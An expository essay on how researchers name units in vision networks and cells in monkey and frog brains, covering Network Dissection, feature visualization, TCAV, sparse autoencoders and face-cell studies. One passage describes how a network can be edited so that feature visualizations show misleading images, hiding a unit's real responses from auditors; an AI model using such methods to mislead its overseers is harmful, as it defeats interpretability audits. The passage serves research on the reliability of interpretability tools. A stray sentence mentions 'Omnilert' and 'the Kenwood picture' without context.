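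Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, uses pictures in which people have outlined and labelled objects, parts and textures. A program marks where the unit is highly active and compares this area with the outlined area for each label:

$$\text{overlap score} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}.$$

Suppose that a unit is highly active over 300 pixels and the outlined dogs cover 500, with 200 pixels in both. The two regions cover 600 pixels in total, so the score for "dog" is 200 / 600, or 0.33. Activity outside the dogs and missed parts of dogs both lower the score, which makes it a stricter test than looking at the pictures that activate the unit most. But the program cannot name a unit after something that nobody has outlined and labelled.

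A language model can also name a feature from the pictures that activate it. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) names features more directly, using a version of CLIP whose features respond to both words and pictures. It runs 98,619 words through the text half and names each feature after the words that activate it most.

### Why the strongest responses can mislead

Suppose that a unit fires on 1,000 pictures in a collection, only 400 of which contain a dog. If its 20 strongest responses are all to dogs, most people would call it a dog detector. The 1,000 pictures are divided as follows.

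| Strength of response | Pictures | With a dog | Precision of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Next 180 | 180 | 140 | 78% |
| Remaining 800 | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| All firings | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

The name "dog" has a precision of 40%, so most of the unit's firings are for something else. Looking at 20 random firings would have exposed the problem, because on average only eight would show dogs. The chance that all 20 would show dogs is about one in 120 million.

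"Dog" may still be a good name if people use the unit only with a high threshold. But the next layer of the network also receives the unit's weaker activity, which is far more common.

Goh and colleagues therefore sampled pictures at many levels of activity and had people label them without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. For one unit, which they named after Donald Trump, more than 90% of the pictures that activated it most strongly, at over 30 standard deviations, were related to him. Weaker activity was less specific and included some responses to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

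A unit named "East Africa" responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium-strength responses were much more common and seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the strongest responses might have used the unit to find national symbols without realising that it often responded to people's appearance.

### Synthesised images that mislead

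In a collection of photographs, two things may appear together so often that nobody can tell which one activates a unit. Feature visualization avoids this problem by synthesising an image that activates the unit. But *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who can edit a network can make a unit's synthesised image show almost anything.

They started with a GoogLeNet unit that responds to feathers, whose activity we can call $F$, and another that responds to donuts, with activity $D$. They added a small classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. This is an easy distinction, because feature visualization starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph. With a large constant $k$, the new unit's activity is

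$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max(0,\; F - k(1 - E)).$$

For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first part is zero and the unit copies the feather unit. For a synthesised image, $E$ is 0, so the unit copies the donut unit. The table uses $k = 100$ and an activity of 5 for whichever object is in the picture.

| Input | $D$ | $F$ | $E$ | Activity of the new unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
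| Photograph of a donut | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Synthesised feather | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthesised donut | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Feature visualization would therefore produce an image of a donut, although the unit does not respond to donuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also found a way to manipulate the synthesised images without the classifier. Synthesised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so they added a component that stays inactive until activity exceeds the highest level seen for photographs. The synthesised images for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change. A company could in principle use such methods to hide from an outside auditor what its network responds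 to.

Their next test used an unmodified GoogLeNet and checked whether photographs and synthesised images of the same category activate similar units as they pass through the network. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same category scored 1 and photographs of different categories scored 0. The similarity between a synthesised image and photographs of its category was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

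Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their warning is fair for the earlier layers, but a synthesised image can differ from a photograph and still reveal something true about a unit. Even if a unit responded to exactly eyes and whiskers, an image crowded with them would activate many units differently from a photograph of a cat. The result weakens the evidence from the synthesised images of the cat-and-car unit, but photographs of both cats and cars also activate that unit.

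Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images with the highest and lowest activity aren't enough, in general, to determine how a unit responds to the images in between. Suppose two units both have their highest activity, 1, for the same picture of a dog and their lowest, 0, for the same picture of a blank wall. For cats, the first unit's activity is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. The two units have the same highest and lowest images, but "dog detector" is a much more accurate name for the second.

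The proof shows that no method can guarantee a correct prediction from those images unless it makes strong further assumptions about the unit. It doesn't show that predictions about ordinary networks are usually wrong. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to suggest names but not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods.

### Predicting a mistake from an association

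Researchers can confirm what a network has learned by predicting how it will respond to something new. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues tested whether they understood a classifier's associations well enough to fool it with ordinary photographs.

Researchers wanted to know what would make a ResNet-50 classify a bee as a fly. They searched for a patch that would make the classifier output "fly" when pasted onto many different photographs of bees. To create the patch, they adjusted the hidden activity of an image generator instead of individual pixels, because such a generator tends to produce recognisable things. The patches they found contained colourful balls.

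A person could now guess that a bee with colourful balls makes the classifier answer "fly". But the patch might have worked because of a faint pattern that people can't see. To rule this out, the researchers looked for an ordinary object with coloured circles and pasted a photograph of a traffic light onto one of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

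This is strong evidence for the association, because a photograph of a traffic light would not contain a pattern computed to fool this network, but weaker evidence about how often the association matters. For most examples, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural objects, and they show the six photographs out of 50 in which the pasted object most raised the network's confidence in the target class. Choosing the six best results has the same drawback as naming a unit after its 20 strongest responses. They describe their evaluation as a proof of concept.

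Written words that fool CLIP provide a similar test, with measured success rates. Goh and colleagues found that a unit for waste containers also responded to the word "trash", and pasting that word onto an image nearly always made the classifier answer "waste container". This supports the association, but "waste container" is still an incomplete name for the unit, because it also responds to necklaces.

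### Changing the examples changes the explanation

Some methods begin with a concept and look for it in the network. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) starts with pictures of the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. It records the activity of one layer for both sets and fits a simple linear classifier to separate them. The direction that points towards the striped pictures, $\mathbf{v}$, becomes the network's "stripes" direction. For a picture that the network classifies as a zebra, the method then calculates

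$$S = \nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\, z_{\text{zebra}} \cdot \mathbf{v},$$

which is how fast the zebra score would rise if the layer's activity $\mathbf{h}$ moved in the stripes direction. A high average over many pictures suggests that stripes matter to the network's idea of a zebra.

TCAV's result depends on the example pictures. An attacker can therefore change the result by altering those pictures, without changing the network, as Brown and Kvinge found in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2022). They used PGD to move the network's hidden activity for each striped picture towards the average for 1,000 unrelated pictures, while changing the picture by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255. TCAV then fitted a direction that had little to do with stripes, so stripes no longer appeared to matter for classifying zebras.

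They also made an irrelevant concept look important by altering photographs of corgis so that the network's hidden activity resembled its response to honeycomb textures. TCAV then scored "corgi" as important for recognising honeycombs. The score reflected a real influence on the network, but the direction it measured was wrongly labelled "corgi".

The attack did not always work well. For example, altered examples of "scaly" barely changed the score for green snakes in one layer, although they changed it much more in another. But perturbations computed for GoogLeNet also distorted TCAV's results on MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer, so an attacker may not need access to the network under study. The perturbations also distorted a form of feature visualization that uses example pictures. Brown and Kvinge measured how different its images looked, and the difference was 0.26 between two clean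 runs and about 1.4 between attacked and clean runs.

A direction can get the wrong name even when nobody interferes. If most of the striped examples are zebras on grass, a linear classifier may separate them from the random pictures partly by the grass. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that such classifiers often score highly while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. High accuracy is therefore not enough to justify naming a direction after the concept.

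### Checking names for autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the different things that a single unit responds to, so their features should be easier to name. Some features are more specific than others. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes one in a vision network that responds mostly to gulls and similar birds, and another that responds most strongly to many kinds of bird, apparently to the head or throat.

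Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested names against labels that people had already given to photographs of birds and everyday scenes. They counted any activity above zero as a firing, so a feature could not earn a good score from its strongest responses alone. The score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

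$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If the imaginary dog unit caught 80% of all dogs, its precision of 40% would give it a score of 0.53.

A single feature often covers only part of what a name describes. "Striped belly" might be split between one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Klotz and colleagues therefore also let up to three features share a name, and counted the name as present if at least one of them fired. These groups matched people's labels better than single features did.

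A feature could still match a label because of something that goes along with it, as in the example of zebras on grass. To test this, the researchers used an image editor to change one attribute, such as a bird's plain belly to a striped one, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. Features named for the added attribute should switch on, and features named for the removed one should switch off. The score is

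$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{added}} - \Delta_{\text{removed}},$$

where each Δ is the share of picture pairs in which the features switch on minus the share in which they switch off.

Suppose there are 100 pairs. The "striped" features switch on in 60 and off in 5, which gives 0.55. The "plain" features switch on in 10 and off in 50, which gives −0.40. The score is the difference, 0.95. A perfect score would be 2, and features unaffected by the change would score 0.

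Trained autoencoders did clearly better on the edited pictures than untrained ones, which scored close to zero. Features for attributes that the editor had left alone stayed stable, which is good evidence against one kind of false firing. These results indicate that the names captured something real. However, the features matched people's labels much less well than linear classifiers trained on those labels did, so the autoencoders had recovered only part of the information in the network.

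Larger autoencoders sometimes had less reliable feature names, even though the names matched people's labels better. With one common design trained on the bird photographs, adding features improved that match, but the score on edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. More features mean more chances of finding one that happens to correlate with a label. Klotz and colleagues recommend using autoencoders of moderate size and testing names both against people's labels and on edited pictures.

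Their edits visibly change a real attribute, so a feature could pass these tests and still respond to an adversarial perturbation. This is a serious gap, since Gorton and Lewis found that a PGD attack nearly tripled the number of active autoencoder features in ResNet18. Many of those features must have fired without the visible content that normally activates them. A better test of robustness would attack each named feature directly and measure the smallest perturbation that makes it fire when the named thing is absent.

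*Beyond SAEs* (2026) measures false firing at every threshold instead of one. For each category, it uses 50 training pictures to select the features that best distinguish that category, then plots their precision against their recall on other pictures. The score is the area under the resulting curve. On ImageNet, where a category makes up about one picture in a thousand, a feature that fired at random would score about 0.001.

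*Sparse CLIP* provides some of the more encouraging evidence that features' names can be accurate. For most of its features, the words that produced the strongest responses matched the pictures that did. One feature responds most strongly only to David Beckham, and another to both dog roses and rose hips. A feature named "British" responds to pictures of currency, buildings and food, but its strongest words are mostly the names of cities. This check is useful because a name taken from the words could easily have failed to fit the pictures. But it compares only the strongest responses, so even the Beckham feature could often respond more weakly to other people.

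## Face cells in the monkey brain that respond to things other than faces

Neuroscientists often name a brain cell after the pictures that make it fire most, much as researchers name the units of a network. The best-known example is the face cell, which responds more to faces than to other objects. Most of the evidence comes from macaque monkeys, whose face cells lie in the inferotemporal cortex, a large region involved in recognising objects. The cells cluster in small "face patches" that researchers can find with a brain scanner.

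Face cells also respond to clocks, fruit and other things that are not faces. One explanation is that they use the same code for every object and respond most to features that happen to be common in faces. The rival explanation is that the brain has a specialised code for faces.

### How researchers identify a face cell

*Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, by Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), uses a typical definition. If $r_f$ is a cell's average firing rate for faces and $r_o$ its average for other objects, both measured above its background rate, then

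$$\text{face selectivity index} = \frac{r_f - r_o}{r_f + r_o}.$$

They count a cell as a face cell if the index is above 0.5, which usually means it responds more than three times as strongly to faces as to the objects.

The result depends on which objects researchers compare with faces. Suppose a cell fires 30 times a second for faces, 5 for chairs and tools, and 15 for clocks and apples. Its index is 0.71 when the comparison objects are chairs and tools, but only 0.33 when they are clocks and apples. The cell therefore passes the test with the first set of objects but fails with the second, just as a "dog detector" became perfect when someone removed the cat from the test pictures.

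Other laboratories use d′, the difference between the average responses to faces and objects divided by their typical spread. If both sets of responses follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1 means that a random face produces a stronger response than a random object 76% of the time. By either measure, a cell can count as a face cell and still respond to other things. The term "face cell" therefore means that a cell's response correlates with faces, although it is easily misread as meaning that the cell responds only to faces.

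### Responses where a face ought to be

Face cells can respond where the surroundings imply a face, even if no face is visible. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) recorded from two monkeys looking at a fixed dot. Each cell responds only to a small part of the visual field, so the researchers moved large photographs behind the dot and mapped which parts of each photograph made the cells fire.

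The cells responded to visible faces, as expected. They also responded more to faces hidden by boxes, masks or paper bags than to the rest of the same photographs. In the two monkeys, activity for visible faces rose above activity for the rest of the picture after 92 and 97 milliseconds. For hidden faces, this took longer, at 119 and 139 milliseconds.

A bit of visible neck or hair might have caused this, so Arcaro and colleagues edited photographs to show the same object above a body and elsewhere. The object produced a stronger response when it was above the body. They also rotated headless bodies to eight angles. The response was generally strongest when the missing head would have fallen on the cells' part of the visual field, though feet in that spot also had some effect. A body did not increase the response to a face that was already clear.

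Whether these responses are false alarms depends on what the cells supposedly detect. If they detect any face in the scene, even a hidden one, they should respond to a person with a paper bag over their head. If they detect only visible faces, that response is a false alarm. Responding to a box pasted above a body is a false alarm in both cases, but an understandable one, because what is above a body is nearly always a head.

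Arcaro and colleagues suggest that the cells learn this association from seeing faces and bodies together. To test whether learning could be enough, they examined AlexNet, which has no category for faces or bodies. Faces and headless bodies produced similar activity in the later layers of the trained network, but not in an untrained copy. This result makes learning a plausible explanation, but it doesn't show that monkeys acquire the association this way.

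### Synthetic images that excite face cells

Bardon and colleagues searched for images that excite face cells without looking like faces. Their method resembles the search that produced fooling images, except that their program showed each image to a monkey and scored the image by how strongly a cell fired.

One cell fired 26 times a second above its background rate for human faces, 18 for monkey faces, and 64 for the final synthetic images. For objects, its rate fell slightly below background. Across all the face cells, the synthetic images were about as effective as photographs of faces.

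The researchers then asked people to describe the images in one word. For images made with face cells, 14% of the answers were "monkey" and 4% were "face". For images made with cells that responded less to faces than to objects, the figures were 3% and 2%. When the researchers used the image generator to copy photographs of faces, people most often called the results "face", "man" or "woman", so the generator could draw recognisable faces.

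The cells tended to respond more strongly to ordinary pictures that people rated as more face-like, even among pictures without faces. But the synthetic images excited the cells strongly despite low ratings. Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells respond to visual features that correlate with faces, not to the concept of a face.

This result refutes the view that face cells respond only to faces, but it gives little evidence of how often they respond to other things in daily life. A search for the strongest response will find unusual images if any exist, including ones a monkey may never see. The frequent answer "monkey" also suggests that the images kept some features of a face, or at least of an animal.

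Those features can be as small as a pair of eyes. Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of ten photographed monkeys. Most of the 208 face-selective cells they studied depended mainly on one part. One cell fired for a particular monkey's eyes whichever mouth, head or body the researchers combined them with. The name "face cell" may be too broad for such a cell, and it also leaves out the responses that other face cells have to clocks.

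### Objects that look like faces to people

If face cells use a general code, their responses to ordinary objects should predict how strongly they respond to faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* by showing monkeys hundreds of objects. A cell's pattern of stronger and weaker responses to the objects predicted how face-selective it was. Colour and simple properties of shape did not explain the relationship.

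The same laboratory then studied objects in which people see a face, such as a handbag with two buckles above a slot. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, showed eight monkeys 100 pictures of such objects and 100 pictures of similar objects in which people see no face. They recorded from 371 sites in the inferotemporal cortex, with each recording combining the activity of several neighbouring cells. The more face-selective a site was, the stronger its response to the illusory faces tended to be relative to the matched objects.

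How easily people see a face in an object explains little of how face cells respond to it. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the cells respond to whatever makes people see a face, using 200 illusory faces that people had rated from 0 ("cannot see a face") to 10 ("easily see a face"). On average, the ratings explained about 0% of the variation in a face-selective site's responses in the central part of the region and about 2% in the part further forward. Combining all the sites to predict the ratings raised the figures to only 2.5% and 6.7%.

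These percentages concern differences among illusory faces, where the cells' overall response hardly followed the degree to which people saw a face. Across a wider range of pictures, the cells' responses are related to people's judgements. Real faces excite the cells far more than chairs do, and Bardon and colleagues found a correlation across ordinary pictures.

The researchers next cut each picture into quarters and either shuffled the quarters or showed them one at a time. Shuffling keeps the buckles and the slot but breaks up the layout of two eyes above a mouth. The table shows the d′ between illusory faces and matched objects as a share of its value for the whole pictures. For people, d′ is calculated from their ratings.

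| What the viewers saw | Central sites | Forward sites | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled quarters | 37% | 57% | 15% |
| Only the quarters with the "eyes" | 75% | 78% | 16% |

The figure for people's ratings of shuffled pictures includes only those who said they never mentally reassembled the pieces. These people mostly stopped seeing a face once the pictures were shuffled. The cells still distinguished the two sets of pictures, mainly by the parts that had served as eyes, even though those parts look like ordinary buckles or egg yolks on their own.

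Layout still affected the cells' responses. The shuffled pictures contained the same "eyes" as the separate quarters but preserved much less of the difference. Shuffling also reduced the difference at sites that were not face-selective, so Sharma and colleagues suspect a general effect of breaking up an object. They chose the pictures for the experiment with separate quarters from the 50 that had produced the strongest responses, so pictures with especially effective parts may be overrepresented. Similarly, a unit's 20 strongest responses can give a misleading idea of the rest.

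They also fitted a model to each site using only its responses to objects without real or illusory faces. The model combined features from a network trained to classify objects. Its predictions of how strongly each site would favour illusory faces correlated with the measurements at 0.71 for the central sites and 0.76 for the forward ones. The network's training photographs included some faces, though not as a category, so its features were not entirely independent of faces.

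It is unclear whether monkeys see these illusory faces. They look at such pictures more than at matched objects, but they also tend to look at small round things. If monkeys don't see the faces, the mismatch may reflect a difference between monkeys and people rather than between a monkey's cells and what it perceives.

In *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, Vinken, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) argue that a few features people can name do not capture what face cells respond to, so renaming them "eye-like part cells" would also be too simple. They compared monkey and human brains by their responses to 700 photographs of varied scenes, without first deciding what any area detects.

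### Altering a face with a model of the cells

The buckles and egg yolks were visible to people. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tested whether less obvious changes could also affect face cells. They tried to alter images of human faces so that the cells would respond as they do to monkey faces.

The researchers first recorded how 22 cells in one monkey responded to about 1,000 pictures, then fitted a network to predict those responses. They used the network's gradient to change a photograph of a human face until the predicted responses resembled the average for monkey faces. They then showed the altered photographs to two monkeys and used a simple classifier to judge whether the cells' activity looked more like a response to a human face or to a monkey face. The classifier was right about 98% of the time for unaltered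 photographs.

At the largest change tested, typically 28 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, 19% of the altered human faces produced activity that the classifier labelled "monkey". People who had more than a second to look called 64% of the altered faces monkeys. The same changes turned upside down had little effect on the cells, so the alterations did not work merely by degrading the image. But a change of 28 steps is easy to see, and may have added some features of a monkey's face.

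Perturbations computed to fool 14 ordinary image classifiers had almost no effect on the cells or on people, even at this size. Fooling the classifiers half the time took a change of about 1.4 steps per pixel, compared with 27 for people and an estimated 32 for the cells. Yuan and colleagues put the difference at more than a hundredfold because they measure the square of the change. Better attacks on brains may narrow the gap, since an attacker can calculate a network's gradient exactly but has only a rough model of the cells.

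The order was different for pictures of random noise. People called half the pictures faces after an estimated change of only 8 steps, while the attack on the classifiers needed a change of 73, more than it would have taken to replace the noise with a suitable photograph of a face. The comparison is uneven because people only had to choose between "face" and "non-face", while the classifiers had to score "human face" above a thousand other categories. Still, the result fits how easily people see faces where there are none.

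When Yuan and colleagues fitted a network model to the cells' responses to one kind of picture, it predicted responses to other kinds poorly, even when the pictures were unaltered. This could mean that the network's features describe the cells badly, or that the cells encode different kinds of picture in different ways.

### A code that changes after a tenth of a second

*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence for a face-specific code. The researchers showed each picture to three monkeys for 150 milliseconds. The main set had 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects.

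Their method relies on a cell's preferred axis, the direction in a space of picture features along which its response rises fastest. They ran each picture through AlexNet, took the activity of a layer with 4,096 units, and compressed it to the 60 combinations that varied most between pictures. Each picture then had a list of 60 numbers, $\mathbf{f}$. For each cell, they found the weights $\mathbf{c}$ that best predicted its firing rate:

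$$r \approx \mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{f} + \text{constant}.$$

The list $\mathbf{c}$ is the preferred axis. The calculation is the same as for a logit, with a cell in place of a category.

In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), Chang and Tsao found that a face cell's firing rate is proportional to a face's position along one axis. Changing a face at right angles to that axis leaves the response the same. They confirmed this by constructing very different faces that produced identical responses in a cell, much like a network's metamers.

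Shi and colleagues calculated two axes for each cell, one from its responses to objects and one from its responses to faces. If a cell has one general code, the two axes should point the same way. They recorded from two face patches, finding 310 cells that responded to pictures in the middle patch and 153 in a patch further forward. For the main comparison, they used the 151 cells in the middle patch that were face-selective and whose two axes could both predict responses to new pictures.

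The object axes mostly pointed towards the region of feature space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions. A cell's face axis could not predict its responses to objects, nor could its object axis predict its responses to faces. A model can fail this way just because the pictures are of an unfamiliar kind. But when the researchers applied the same analysis to face-selective units in AlexNet, which have only one axis by design, the face and object axes did correlate.

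They then recalculated the axes in 20-millisecond windows. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, a cell's face axis roughly matched its object axis. At around 100 milliseconds, the face axes changed across the population in less than 20 milliseconds. In the two main dimensions of the feature space, the face axes of 62% of the cells clearly reversed direction. In the forward patch, 57% did so, slightly later. The object axes stayed the same throughout.

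In a hypothetical example of a reversal, a cell's firing rate is at first four times a picture's roundness. After the switch, its response to a face is 28 minus four times the roundness, plus three times the eye spacing, so for a given eye spacing, rounder faces now make it fire less. Its response to objects still follows the original rule.

| Picture | Roundness | Eye spacing | Early response | Late response | Average |
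|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | 5 | −1 | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Face B | 4 | +1 | 16 | 15 | 15.5 |
| Clock | 3 | none | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Chair | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 14, the early response is a perfect face detector for these four pictures. The late response would miss face A, but it separates the two faces much better. Real cells also began to respond to many new details of faces, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the chin.

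To test what the switch does, Shi and colleagues reconstructed faces from the activity of many cells. With enough cells, the reconstructions were more accurate when they used activity from after the switch than from before it. A program fitted to the early activity failed completely on the late activity. The researchers conclude that the cells first help detect a face and then help tell faces apart.

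### What triggers the change

A strong response alone does not cause the cells' axes to change. The 100 objects that excited the cells most produced an average response 1.29 times that of the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces caused the change. Pictures of animal bodies without faces could also excite the cells more than some faces did without causing the change, while some degraded pictures of faces caused it despite weak responses.

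This suggests a better test than firing rate for whether a face patch processes a picture as a face. If the axes reverse, the cells that fire most in the early response should be among those that fire least in the later one. Shi and colleagues scored individual pictures by this reversal. Human and monkey faces reliably showed it, dog faces varied, and objects that look like faces showed a weaker reversal.

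The score is only partly independent of human categories, although the researchers describe it as independent. They measured only the cells' activity, but converted it into a score using a classifier trained on pictures already labelled "face" or "object".

The switch may not be unique to faces either. Many cells outside the face patches also changed their axes for the kind of picture that excited them most, though usually less strongly and consistently. So the code after 100 milliseconds may be specific to faces, while the mechanism that produces it is common in the region. The researchers suspect that connections between nearby cells cause the switch, because the middle patch switched before the forward one and so was probably not driven by it.

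Outside researchers accept the change more readily than its interpretation as a move from detecting faces to distinguishing them. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Johannes Fahrenfort of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam says that it might instead reflect a change in how the brain organises the picture, or in conscious experience. The reconstructions support the researchers' interpretation, but either of Fahrenfort's alternatives could also come with better information about identity.

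### Why the time of measurement matters

Supporters of a general code can still cite the early response as evidence. The object axes that Shi and colleagues found pointed towards faces, which explains how Vinken and colleagues could predict a cell's face selectivity from its responses to objects. Those responses do not predict which faces will excite the cell most after 100 milliseconds. Supporters of a face-specific code can cite that later period, along with the finding that the axes do not change in response to objects.

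Neither side can claim that face cells respond only to faces. After the cells switch how they respond to faces, they continue to respond to objects, using the same axes as before. The Transmitter's summary therefore goes too far in describing the cells as switching to attend to faces "exclusively".

Many earlier experiments could not have detected this switch. Sharma and colleagues averaged activity over the first 150 milliseconds of the response, which combines the two periods. In the invented cell, face A produces the stronger response early and the weaker one late, so the average hides most of the difference. Averaging could similarly have weakened the link between the cells' responses and people's ratings of illusory faces. The size of this effect is uncertain because the switch was weaker for illusory faces, and some may not have triggered it at all.

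Arcaro and colleagues found responses to objects placed above bodies in the later period. They averaged activity from 100 to 250 milliseconds in one monkey and from 150 to 300 in the other, mostly after the switch seen with visible faces. These late responses do not necessarily support the face-specific view, because they could be strong without using the face-specific code, as the responses to faceless animals were.

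Measuring responses to illusory and hidden faces in 20-millisecond steps would help distinguish these possibilities, but it would not show what the monkey sees. Doris Tsao, a researcher on the 2026 study, predicts in The Transmitter that the code will change when an observer sees an object as a face. Her group hopes to train monkeys to report a face by pointing to its features. If the same electrical outlet triggered the switch only when a monkey pointed to the outlet's "eyes", the switch would be a much better sign of seeing a face than a high firing rate is.

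## The frog's bug detector, and what a detector's purpose settles

It is hard to say what evolution shaped a face cell to do, since the cell seems to help both with finding faces and with telling them apart. The frog looks like an easier case, because it eats flies and some cells in its eye respond to small, dark, moving things. Those cells also respond when the thing isn't a fly, and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether those responses are mistakes. Some have extended their answers to trained networks.

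### The fibres that respond to a moving speck

Earlier researchers had mostly tested the frog's eye with small spots of light. For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues used a wider range of objects and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve. The frog faced the inside of a grey hemisphere 14 inches across, and the researchers moved objects over its surface with magnets.

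They found four main groups of fibres, which respond to sharp edges, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming. The convexity fibres interested them most. Each covers a patch of the visual field a few degrees wide (a thumb at arm's length is about two degrees wide).

| What the frog saw | Response of a convexity fibre |
|---|---|
| Small dark object that enters the patch and stops | Strong and lasting |
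| The same object after a tenth of a second of darkness | None until it moves again |
| Straight edge of a large dark object | None |
| Corner of a large dark square | Good |
| Pattern of dots that moves as a whole | Little or none |
| One dot that moves against the pattern | As if the dot were alone |
| Moving colour photograph of flowers and grass | None |
| Fly-sized object that moves across the photograph | Excellent |
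| The same object fixed to the moving photograph | None |
| Object lighter than its background | Almost none, unless it casts a shadow |

The responses depend on how large an object looks, and so on its distance. The fly-sized object was about 3 millimetres wide and 18 centimetres from the eye. A bird with a 30-centimetre wingspan looks just as wide at 17 metres, so a single fibre's response could not distinguish the two by size.

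Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they had been "tempted" to call these fibres "bug perceivers". Elsewhere in the paper they used the more neutral "net convexity detectors", and in a follow-up, *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues called them "movement-gated, dark convex boundary detectors". The catchier name lasted, and Heeger teaches the work under the title "Bug Detectors" in *Perception Lecture Notes*.

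The evidence for the neutral name is better. The researchers changed one property of the stimulus at a time and noted which changes affected the response, a test that nobody outside Omnilert could run on the Kenwood picture. The follow-up describes the stimuli as silhouettes cut from matte paper, so the responses that inspired the name "bug perceivers" seem to have been responses to paper. The word "bug" came from what frogs eat. Lettvin and colleagues observed that a frog will starve among motionless food but will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. They recorded from frogs that were sitting still, so the recordings don't show that these particular fibres trigger the leap, though most of the philosophical debate assumes something like that.

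### Why correlation can't identify a mistake

Suppose a convexity fibre fires 100 times in a pond, 95 times at flies and 5 times at drifting seeds. In a laboratory, it also fires at dark pellets. These are the precisions of some possible names for the fibre in the pond.

| Name | Precision in the pond |
|---|---|
| Fly detector | 95% |
| Fly-or-seed detector | 100% |
| Detector of small, dark, moving things | 100% |

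A name gives the detector perfect precision when it turns the apparent mistakes into correct responses. Renaming the fibre a "fly, seed or pellet" detector would do this for the pellets. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this problem, called the disjunction problem, against the theory that a state represents whatever causes it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the crude causal theory. If someone takes crumpled newspaper blowing down a street for a cat, the newspaper has caused a "cat" state, so the theory implies that "cat" means "cat or crumpled newspaper" and that the person has made no mistake.

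We can't identify errors just by measuring information more carefully. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who puts on glasses that flip the image and then reaches to the wrong side for an object. The person's brain still has as much information about where things are, because the flip is perfectly regular. To call the reach an error, we need a standard that doesn't come from the correlation between the brain's states and the locations of objects.

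### Dretske and Fodor

Fred Dretske looked for that standard in a state's function. He started with a strict notion of indication. A state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if, in the relevant circumstances,

$$P(C \mid R) = 1.$$

In classifier terms, a detector indicates flies only if its precision for flies is 100%. Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A state can fail to perform its function, so it can misrepresent.

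The strict definition causes a problem in the frog's case. If 5% of the fibre's firings in the ancestral pond were at seeds, it never indicated flies, so selection can't have favoured it for indicating them. It did indicate small, dark, moving things, and also small dark patches on the retina.

Dretske saw a version of this problem in marine bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down towards the oxygen-free mud they need. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. This is a mistake only if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud. If their function is to indicate magnetic north, they have responded correctly to the local field. Dretske therefore suggested for a time that a detector has definite content only if it can learn new ways of recognising the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues could replace that thing as its content. This would deny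 definite content to any inborn detector that can't learn new cues, possibly including the frog's, and he later dropped the general requirement.

Fodor's own answer, called asymmetric dependence, doesn't appeal to history. Suppose a person on a dark night mistakes a cow for a horse. The cow causes the thought "horse" by looking like a horse, which works only because horses cause that thought. Horses don't depend on cows in this way, and would still cause the thought if the person learned never to confuse the two. On Fodor's theory, "horse" therefore means horse, and the response to the cow is an error.

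The frog's responses to flies and pellets have no such asymmetry. The fibre responds to both because it responds to small, dark, moving things in general, so we could not stop it from responding to one without also stopping it from responding to the other. The fibre therefore represents small, dark, moving things, and responding to a pellet is not a mistake.

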